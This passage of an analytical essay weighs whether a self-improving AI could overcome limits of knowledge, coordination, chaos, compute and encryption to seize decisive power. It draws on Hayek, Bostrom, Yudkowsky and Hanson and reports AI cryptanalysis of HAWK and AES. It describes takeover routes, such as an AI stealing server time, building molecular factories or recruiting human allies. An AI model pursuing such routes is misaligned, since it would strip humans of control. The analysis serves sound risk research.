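These are the best possible figures, which a coder can approach by encoding many villages' reports together. The centre can never know the harvests exactly, because a perfect description of a continuous quantity would take infinitely many bits. But ten bits per village bring the typical error down to eight kilograms, which is accurate enough for any tax collector. The formula therefore supports the claim that complete knowledge is impossible, but undermines the claim that nobody can know enough for practical purposes.

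Hayek can still reply that a good compression scheme depends on knowing in advance which errors matter. If a central planner asks for ten bits about the harvest, those bits won't show that a bridge on the road to market is cracked. The planner would discover that it needed different information only when the bridge collapsed.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) extends the theory to agents of unequal ability. It derives a minimum number of bits needed to convey what one agent knows to another, equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the sender can tell apart minus the same logarithm for the receiver. If the sender distinguishes 1,024 kinds of situation and the receiver 16, the minimum is 10 − 4 = 6 bits. A powerful AI therefore needs many bits to explain itself to people. When people report to an AI that makes finer distinctions than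 they do, the difference is negative, so the bound doesn't restrict them.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

A ruler who had gathered all the facts about the present would still want to know the future. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked through the example of pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold, so after n bounces an initial error δ₀ becomes:

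δₙ = δ₀ × 5ⁿ

An error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres, about the size of a disk, after 12 bounces. Predicting one more bounce requires the first measurement to be five times as precise, which means another 2.3 bits of information about where the ball started. Predicting three more bounces requires it to be 125 times as precise.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no amount of intelligence can keep predictions precise indefinitely, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at atomic scales, which chaos can amplify to visible size surprisingly quickly. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the point to stories in which a captive AI makes one remark, foreseeing that it will slightly change the listener's tone of voice and set off a long chain of events. Some facts about human brains seem too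 unpredictable for such a scheme to work.

These arguments make very long, delicate plots implausible, but few routes to power require such plots. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do but denies that these limits would keep it from outsmarting humanity and taking over. In the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter adds that a capable planner would choose plans that do not require predicting unpredictable events.

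An agent that can act repeatedly needs even less foresight. A pinball player doesn't calculate twelve bounces ahead, because the flippers allow a correction each time the ball comes down. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold some chaotic systems on a chosen path. The nudges work because these systems are so sensitive to small changes, which is also why long forecasts of them fail. Chaos therefore prevents a ruler from planning a whole century at once, but the ruler can still watch and correct every day.

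### What coordination costs

Some physicists and computer scientists have tried to measure the burden of keeping many minds in step. Anand (2025), in *Coordination Requires Simplification*, derives a minimum number of bits, L, for N agents with d possibly conflicting objectives to agree to within a precision ε:

L ≥ N K log₂K (1 − ρ) + [N(N − 1)/2] × [d(d + 3)/2] × log₂(1/ε)

K is the complexity, in bits, of each agent's model of the world, and ρ is the overlap between the models. The first term is the communication needed to share the models. In the second term, N(N − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of agents, and each pair exchanges d(d + 3)/2 numbers describing their objectives. For large groups the second term dominates, so the total communication grows as N²d².

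Anand illustrates this with a restaurant bill. Eight diners who want to account for what each person ate, fairness, dietary restrictions and differences in wealth would have to exchange about 1,210 bits. That exceeds human working memory, which he puts at around 100 bits, so they split the bill evenly. Groups settle on rules that everyone can find and accept, even when fairer or more accurate ones exist.

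For 100 agents with two objectives and a precision of 0.01, Anand gives a second term of about 76,000 bits, but his formula yields about 164,000. Either amount far exceeds human working memory, but a computer can easily store it, since 164,000 bits is about 20 kilobytes. Even for eight billion agents, the formula gives only about 10²¹ bits, which would fit on about 130 million one-terabyte drives.

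The quadratic growth also depends on the assumption that every pair must exchange objectives separately. If each of 100 agents instead reports once to a centre, 100 reports replace 4,950 exchanges. Anand objects that the centre would have to process all the reports and would be a single point of failure. But the processing grows only in proportion to N, and the risk of failure is a reason to build backups, not proof that a centre cannot work. Anand calculates that even a two-level hierarchy reduces the growth to N^(4/3), although coordination is then incomplete. For example, twenty groups of five have 200 pairs within groups and 190 pairs of groups, or 390 in all.

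His theorem is about reaching agreement, in any case. A ruler who gives orders does not need the subjects to agree with one another.

Experiments suggest that teams of AI agents often avoid the quadratic growth in messages. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which AI agents wrote programs together. Messages grew almost quadratically up to eight agents, mostly because of an early round of introductions. In the one task that went up to sixteen agents, the average number of messages stayed flat, at 47.0 for eight agents and 46.8 for sixteen, as the agents began to address the whole team at once.

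In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Coordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight. These measurements fitted a hierarchy much better than a company in which everyone needs to talk to everyone, where coordination would have taken 96 per cent of working time with eight specialists.

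An earlier study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), found that overhead rose more steeply. The number of reasoning turns grew as N^1.72, where N is the number of agents, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. With a fixed amount of computation, each agent had too little left for its own reasoning in teams of more than three or four. Together, the three studies indicate that overhead depends heavily on how the team organises itself, but none involved more than a few dozen agents, so they give little guidance about billions.

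More bandwidth does not fix every failure, either. Destefanis and Aste gave one team of eight agents a calculation with eight steps, one per agent, and the team failed all ten times. Each time, the agents failed to agree on whether to round at every step or only at the end. The specification gave the rule and the agents discussed it in every run, but it fell between two agents' jobs.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes low communication bandwidth as a main reason human organisations need deep hierarchies, and predicts that collectives of AI agents will allow more centralised planning and decision-making. If so, part of Hayek's case depends on the limits of human communication and would weaken as machines took over the work.

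### Knowing everything and controlling enough

These limits on knowledge constrain power only if premise 3 is true, that is, if dominating people requires knowing their minds or directing them in detail. History offers many counterexamples. William of Normandy conquered England in 1066 without speaking the language of its people, and he ruled it for almost twenty years before he ordered the Domesday survey to record who held which land.

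Gillis's comparison has the same weakness. The real Stalin never satisfied his subjects' desires, and millions of them starved in the early 1930s, yet he stayed in power until his death. Hayek showed that a planner would use resources badly, which is different from showing that a planner would lose control.

Rulers can also reduce how much they need to know. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and simple land registers so that officials could tax and conscript people they had never met. Rulers can also leave most decisions to others. Shalizi notes that central banks steer whole economies by setting a few prices, which probably takes much less computation than a full plan. A singleton could let Hayek's market run, read the prices like everyone else and collect taxes.

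In 1956 the cyberneticist Ross Ashby gave premise 3 a mathematical form, the law of requisite variety. Anand summarises it as the requirement that a controller match the complexity of its environment, but how closely it must match depends on how many outcomes are acceptable. Suppose 1,024 different disturbances can hit a system, and that under any one response, each leads to a different outcome. To force a single outcome, the controller needs 1,024 responses and ten bits of information to choose among them. If any of 256 outcomes is acceptable, it may need only four responses and two bits.

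A ruler who only wants to stay in power needs less information because a very wide range of outcomes is acceptable. Force reduces the need for information further, because it can produce the same outcome in many different situations. Cutting off a town's electricity stops its arms factory whether the owners are rebels, smugglers or foreign agents.

Ignorance still harms a ruler. Suppose ten people in a city of 100,000 are plotting a revolt, and the ruler has a test for disloyalty that is right 99 per cent of the time. The test will flag nearly all the plotters, along with about 1,000 innocent people. The ruler can arrest everyone it flags, which fills prison cells with innocent people and angers their families, or hold back and leave the plotters free. When the north of England rebelled in 1069, William could not tell rebels from farmers, so his army burned crops and villages across Yorkshire.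 He kept the north, but the Domesday survey still listed many of its estates as waste sixteen years later.

The defensible version of the argument is that central control is possible but wasteful, and that it leaves room for resistance wherever the ruler's knowledge is poor. This constrains a ruler more if it has competitors. If two powers start with equal resources and one wastes a third of them on bad plans and needless garrisons, the other can pull ahead. A power that has already defeated every rival can waste a third and stay in control, as long as the remainder is enough to put down revolts.

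## The case that self-improving AI overcomes these limits

An AI could defeat its rivals without reading their secrets or gathering everyone's knowledge if it improved fast enough to outgrow them. The statistician I. J. Good described how this might start in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to advance far faster from then on than it ever had.

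Good (1965) gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

In the 1962 essay, Good also answered premise 2, that knowledge is lost or delayed as it moves between minds. Human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow, but machines could be linked so closely that calling them one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Good suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines might connect by satellite and decide to merge, which he saw as a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen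 by 1978.

### Returns on thinking

The explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" happen depends on how much further improvement an AI gets out of each improvement. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons that came out immediately had given the same k on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

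Yudkowsky describes three ways AI could go. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that self-improvement stalls. For example, if w units of work improve an AI only in proportion to log w, going from a thousand units to a million doubles the gain. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs speed up the whole world economy, perhaps until it doubles every one to twelve months, but no single AI contributes more than a small share of the progress. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI improves itself so fast that the rest of the world hardly matters.

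Yudkowsky takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously mainly because an AI could improve its own brain, which people have never been able to do. Farming, science and computers all made people richer, but no one could use that wealth to buy a bigger or faster brain. He also argues from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that further improvements did not become drastically harder as brains improved, though he admits that he is oversimplifying, and evolution's pace is weak evidence of how hard engineers will find the same task.

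In his example of an intelligence explosion, the AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other people's servers. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses the products to build molecular factories. It does all this without breaking encryption or collecting the knowledge that farmers have. Later, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, learned to predict the structures of most proteins, but the other steps, including molecular factories, have not followed.

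### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how fast self-improvement could let one project dominate the others. A project depends at first on its human engineers. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. If the system then improves quickly, the project may gain a decisive strategic advantage before any other project reaches the crossover.

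Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises Bostrom's reasoning about the gap between the leading project and its rivals. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasts decades, a project one year behind is nearly level with the leader. If it lasts a week, that project has not begun its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If growth accelerates, even a follower that starts before the leader finishes can be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. In *The polarity problem*, the outcome likewise depends on how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power compared with the lag before its rivals appear.

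Bostrom also thinks that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of humans to use such an advantage. A government facing even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not take the gamble, as a member of Grace's online reading group pointed out, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might.

Another member offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as evidence that a small, technologically superior force can beat an empire of millions. Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to smallpox and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. The conquests are also evidence against premise 3, since the Spanish knew very little about the people they conquered.

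### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get so far ahead, because useful ideas spread. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It makes tools that help make better tools, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this in real life. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968, and he understood unusually early that computers could help people build better computer tools. But his team did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early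 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these have to come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't make them smarter. Yudkowsky considered the human brain a better precedent, which allowed one species to dominate the others. Hanson agreed that some early innovations had a single winner, since all known life seems to descend from one form. But farming and industry had many winners, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors.

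Hanson returned to the question on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's book. He sees intelligence as the ability to do many mental tasks using many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it. A small project, he argued, would have to improve thousands of modules faster than the rest of the world combined. Self-improvement would not give it an edge if everyone else's software benefited from the same feedback. If it kept its discoveries secret, it would give up the revenue from selling them. Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to a blacksmith in the year 1000 forging "industry" by himself.

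*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes fifteen of Hanson's arguments against a sudden local intelligence explosion. Hanson argues, among other things, that new designs for AI systems have mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that better algorithms seem to follow better hardware, and that humans probably beat other primates by sharing culture. He adds in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most innovation consists of many small steps. He also said there that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong, but his point about small steps does not depend on that forecast.

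In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quantified the objection, estimating that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to out-compete the rest of the world. A member of the reading group replied that the team could steal from others or concentrate on defeating a few armies instead of out-producing the world. Christiano thought theft was unlikely to work because AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, so other people were more likely to seize a rich AI firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

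The leading AI developers are no longer small. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that these companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. By Christiano's calculation, a team spending $100 billion needs only a hundredfold rise in productivity.

### Two rivals in a growth model

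A simple equation isolates what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about. Let x be the amount of useful research built into a developer's AI. If the AI does the developer's further research, the rate at which x grows depends on x itself:

dx/dt = x^(1+a)

The proportional growth rate of x is then x^a. When a is 0, x grows at a constant percentage rate, like money in a bank account. When a is positive, the percentage rate rises as x grows. When a is negative, the rate falls as x grows, because the easy discoveries run out faster than the AI improves.

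Suppose two rivals start at 1.1 and 1.0 and learn nothing from each other.

- With a = 0, each follows x = x₀eᵗ, where x₀ is its starting value. The ratio between them stays at 1.1 for ever.
- With a = 1, each follows x = x₀/(1 − x₀t). At t = 0.9 the leader has 1.1/0.01 = 110 and the follower has 1/0.1 = 10, so the ratio is 11. The leader is then adding research 121 times as fast.
- With a = −1, each follows x = x₀ + t. By t = 9 the leader has 10.1 and the follower 10, and the ratio keeps shrinking towards 1.

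With a = 1, the leader's x would become infinite at about t = 0.91, which is physically impossible. So a can stay positive only for a limited time, and the leader gains a decisive advantage only if it gets far enough ahead before a falls.

The delay between the rivals, unlike the ratio, stays constant. In all three cases, the follower reaches the leader's starting point after about 0.1 units of time, then follows the same path with that delay. A follower that stays three months behind may therefore be catching up, holding its position or falling far behind, depending on a.

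Hanson's leaks would shorten the delay. If the follower could copy every advance within three months, it would never be further behind than that. But when *a* is positive, the leader makes more progress in each three-month period than in the last. Hanson's conclusion holds only if *a* is close to zero or negative, or if leaks speed up along with the research.

### Estimates of a

Economists who study AI progress estimate a closely related number, r, the returns to research effort. It is how many times the effective research workforce doubles when the total research done so far, x, doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the workforce is proportional to x^r. Since x grows at a rate proportional to the workforce, dx/dt is also proportional to x^r, so a = r − 1.

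Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research. These range from 1.2 to 1.9, which puts *a* between 0.2 and 0.9. If *r* stayed that high and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

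*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, gives a median *r* of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so *a* could be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.6. Forethought puts the chance that progress would keep accelerating after its initial jump at about 60 per cent.

A single r treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. Without progress in capability,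 the tasks that only humans can do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same chips across them.

Tadepalli estimates from recent data that returns are 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency. The lower return limits the rate of progress, so a is about 0.07, and the 95 per cent interval for efficiency puts a between −0.55 and 1.52. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest, so better measurements of efficiency would improve forecasts more than better measurements of anything else in the model.

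All these estimates rely on past software progress, which is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it may come from better data, and much of the rest from a handful of innovations that work better at larger scale. If so, the gains from those innovations depended on growing computing power, and an AI with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to repeat them.

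### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* estimates how easily thinking can replace experiments, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, thinking is a good substitute for experiments, so self-improvement could continue. The other model accounts for the increasing computing power that frontier experiments require, and finds that extra thinking is almost useless without extra chips. Chan and colleagues consider the question open because it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems or whether researchers can learn enough from small ones.

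Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the pessimistic case with a formula economists often use for inputs that need each other. With a fixed stock of chips, a workforce L times today's and equal weights on the two inputs, it becomes:

speed-up = (½ L^(−0.2) + ½)^(−5)

A workforce a thousand times larger speeds up research only about tenfold, and one a million times larger about 24-fold. Even with unlimited workers, the speed-up cannot exceed 32-fold (2⁵). These figures assume an exponent of −0.2, and Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying that no good estimate of this exponent exists for AI research.

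A limit on the speed of AI progress prevents a runaway explosion but may still leave a leader far ahead. If progress levels off at thirty times today's pace, a follower three months behind lacks advances that would take seven and a half years at today's pace. A shortage of chips also favours whoever owns the most, because rivals can copy ideas more easily than chip factories. A report from the think tank RAND models two competing economies in which gaps in technology, use and hardware feed one another, and examines when this feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. For example, a leader might sell AI services, spend the income on chips and use the chips to improve its AI.

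### Whether hard problems slow everyone equally

The software developer and author Ramez Naam has a more theoretical reason to expect a negative value of a. He argues that designing minds gets disproportionately harder as they get smarter. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. In the growth model, this corresponds to a = −0.5, because doubling the accumulated research multiplies intelligence by only √2.

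The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI can already "design" a mind as intelligent as itself by copying itself, and that it can get past a harder step by using more computers. Gwern adds that even if improvement stopped at some level well above human intelligence, people would still be unable to control events.

Gwern argues against the broader claim that complexity theory keeps AI close to human ability. He disputes each of its three assumptions: that useful tasks are intractable, that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the rest, and that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.

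An approximate answer is usually good enough, as in Pebblebed's route-planning example, and it can be very close to the best one. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Most proofs of hardness are about the worst case, which planners rarely face. An agent can also change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor, much as the governments in Scott's book made their subjects easier to count.

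Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, which are differences in speed that don't depend on the size of the problem. Specialised hardware and careful programming can create such differences. If one agent runs a thousand times faster than another, it can handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time when the work grows with the square of the problem's size, but only about ten elements larger when the work doubles with each extra element.

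Finally, small advantages compound. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. By the standard rating formula, Komodo should score about 94 per cent of the points. If it wins each game with that probability, it wins a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. An investor who earns 6 per cent a year instead of 5 ends up about 2.6 times as rich after a century.

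These replies refute the idea that complexity keeps all agents roughly equal, but not premise 1, because an approximate key is useless to a codebreaker. However, an AI that can design better weapons, run better companies and win more negotiations may be able to dominate others without breaking their encryption.

### Strategy stealing

The growth model compares how much research two rivals have done, not how much power they have. One way to infer power from research is to assume strategy stealing, meaning that a more capable agent can copy any strategy open to a less capable one. If this assumption holds, the more capable agent can always do at least as well as the less capable one, and sometimes better because it has more options.

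In nature, success usually limits itself. A predator that hunts very well runs short of prey, and the surviving prey are the ones that are good at escaping. Because the best way to live depends on what others are doing, different species coexist even under fierce competition. That balance breaks down if one trait helps its owner whatever the others do. Humans are slower than tigers and swim worse than dolphins, but their intelligence lets them build cars and submarines. If intelligence works like this at every level, a dominant AI could create a specialist for every niche and still control them all.

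The assumption fails if additional intelligence costs more than it earns. A machine that is 1 per cent better at trading but uses ten times the electricity may lose money.

It also fails where a strategy depends on holding a particular position. A clever outsider may know what a central bank governor would announce, but markets won't move when the outsider says it. Armies obey particular people, and a country that controls a strait can charge tolls that a smarter inland country cannot. Those who hold such positions may keep them for a long time, even against a more intelligent rival.

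General ability may not include every special skill. A brilliant physicist can be a worse cook than someone with no scientific talent, though this would limit an AI less than a person if the AI could train copies of itself for particular jobs. If enough different agents already exist when one pulls ahead, they can form a coalition that no single strategy beats. Such agents would exist in Hanson's world of shared innovation, but Bostrom's fast takeoff would leave them little time to organise.

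### What a lag of months would mean

The shortest leads in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months. Outsiders cannot easily measure the lead in AI, because developers use new systems internally before releasing them, as Chan and colleagues point out.

Their paper also reports that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

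Extrapolating from recent trends, Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also take seriously the possibility that developers will fully automate AI research within the next few years. But they caution that AI can do well on benchmarks without making real work more productive.

What a three-month lag would mean by then depends on a. Suppose that the leader's accumulated research is growing at a rate that would double it every six months, and that a follower stays exactly three months behind. The growth model gives these ratios between the two:

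| a | Ratio today | After the leader grows 10-fold | After 100-fold | After 1,000-fold | Time for the leader to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 44 years |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 5 years |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 3.38 | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 1.35 | 4.47 | 35.7 | 348 | 8.6 months |

At a = −0.5, Naam's value, the lag soon makes little difference. At a = 0, the leader keeps a useful edge, but two followers who pooled their efforts would outweigh it. At a = 0.2, Forethought's median, outweighing the leader would eventually take four followers. At a = 1, it would take hundreds, and they would have less than nine months to form a coalition.

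AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that even gradual growth may let one project win. The table is consistent with this, because at a = 0.2 the ratio more than doubles over nearly three years without a sudden jump. Whether a ratio of three or four is decisive depends on the contest, since it may be enough to win a cyberwar but not to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

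The leader also has to use its advantage before the follower reaches the capabilities the leader had when it attacked. If the follower is three months behind, the leader has about three months. An attack on rivals' computers might be quick enough, and Chan and colleagues say that in cyberspace a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Building a robot army would take longer, unless AI had already sped up the factories.

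## Whether encryption survives AI that is better at mathematics

An AI that leads its rivals in research would probably lead them in mathematics too. That threatens most encryption, because its security depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice, and better mathematics could make them solvable.

Anyone can run an encryption program and see that it takes little computation, but proving that codebreaking takes a lot means ruling out every possible method. As of 2022, the best general result of this kind showed only that certain functions need about 3.1 logic gates for each input bit, or roughly 800 gates for a 256-bit input. By comparison, users of a typical code hope that an attacker needs 2¹²⁸ steps to break it.

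Cryptographers therefore trust a code once many experts have tried and failed to break it. This has misled them before. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code that relied on the difficulty of packing a knapsack exactly full, and Adi Shamir broke it four years later. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Human experts' failure to break a code is also weak evidence that a better mathematician would fail.

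### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds consistent with what mathematicians have proved. He explained them with a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy embarrassed his teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. The teacher wants revenge, so he looks for a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer the teacher can show to the class.

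| World | What the teacher can do | What secrecy survives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing, because Gauss quickly solves any problem whose answer the teacher can quickly check (P = NP, or nearly) | Only information-theoretic methods, such as the one-time pad |
| Heuristica | Find a problem that takes Gauss a week, but only by searching for about a week | The same |
| Pessiland | Easily set problems that Gauss cannot solve, but without knowing the answers himself | The same |
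| Minicrypt | Set problems that Gauss cannot solve, then reveal the answers | Ciphers for people who already share a key, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Agree on a problem and its answer with a favourite pupil while Gauss listens, and still defeat him | Everything in Minicrypt, plus secret messages between people who have never met |

Encryption needs a hard problem whose answer the user knows, because the answer is the key. Heuristica and Pessiland contain hard problems, but no one there can efficiently generate them along with their answers, so ordinary encryption fails in those worlds too.

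Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has ruled out even Algorithmica. The worlds describe what happens as keys get longer, so they don't determine whether any particular code is secure. If P equalled NP but the fastest method took n¹⁰⁰ steps, using that method against a 128-bit key would still take 2⁷⁰⁰ steps. And even in Cryptomania, some public-key codes could turn out to be weak.

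The difference between Cryptomania and Minicrypt matters for keeping power divided. In Minicrypt, people who have met once can exchange 256-bit keys and write to each other safely for the rest of their lives, without the endless supply of key material that the pad requires. In a group of a thousand, each member would store 999 keys, or about 32 kilobytes. But strangers would need a go-between, such as a server that shares a key with every user and issues a fresh key to any two who want to talk, and whoever runs that server could read everything. Established groups could therefore keep their secrets, but new coalitions would be harder to form.

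Merkle found a partial way round this as a student in 1974. One person publishes a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a label and a key. The other person solves one at random and announces its label, and both then use that key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle had that label, so she has to solve half a million on average, which takes 500 billion steps. In 2009 Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved that schemes using only an idealised one-way function can't do much better, because the work needed to break them grows at most as the square of the users' work. That may be enough against an eavesdropper with similar computing power, but a ruler with a million times as much could find the key about as quickly as the users do.

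### Why public-key codes are more exposed

Public-key codes work because certain mathematical objects have a convenient structure. In a toy version of the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two strangers openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The first picks a secret number, 6, and announces 8, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. The second picks 15 and announces 19, the remainder for 5¹⁵. The first then raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key.

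The exchange works because (5⁶)¹⁵ equals (5¹⁵)⁶. An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, but to get the key she has to work out 6 or 15, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. This is easy with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or points on an elliptic curve.

Attackers can exploit the same regularity. RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. In 1977 one of its inventors, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in eight months in 1993 and 1994, using faster computers and much better mathematics. An RSA key now needs about 3,072 bits to be as secure as a 128-bit symmetric key. An elliptic-curve key needs only 256 bits, because the best published attack on a well-chosen curve of that size takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

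Symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides use the same key, do not need this kind of structure. Their designers can choose any scrambling that is fast to compute and hard to untangle, then repeat it for as many rounds as they like. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green doubts that more intelligence alone will break such ciphers. By contrast, people have found only a handful of structures that support public-key codes, and he thinks too few mathematicians have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

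### HAWK and AES in July 2026

The first strong evidence about AI codebreaking came on 28 July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found on two very different targets.

HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review and was in the third round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker has to work out how two descriptions of the same lattice fit together. Claude found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice that makes this easier. Earlier researchers had shown that a symmetry of this kind would help, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice.

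The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The human operator was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. For the smallest version, which the designers provided as a challenge, the expected number of steps fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Green reports that the code runs in a few hours. The versions meant for real use are still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore their security. But larger keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction, so Green thinks it is now very unlikely to become a standard. He was struck that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

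The second target was a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Claude at first insisted there was nothing to find, and its operator had to keep urging it to look for original ideas. Three days after the operator's last message, it found a way to avoid guessing one value from 256 possibilities. With further refinements, this made the best earlier attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster.

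The improved attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations. The attacker must also get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses, which would take about 1.3 quadrillion years at a billion messages per second. Green considers the attack a modest improvement on work from 2013 and is not sure it would be faster in practice.

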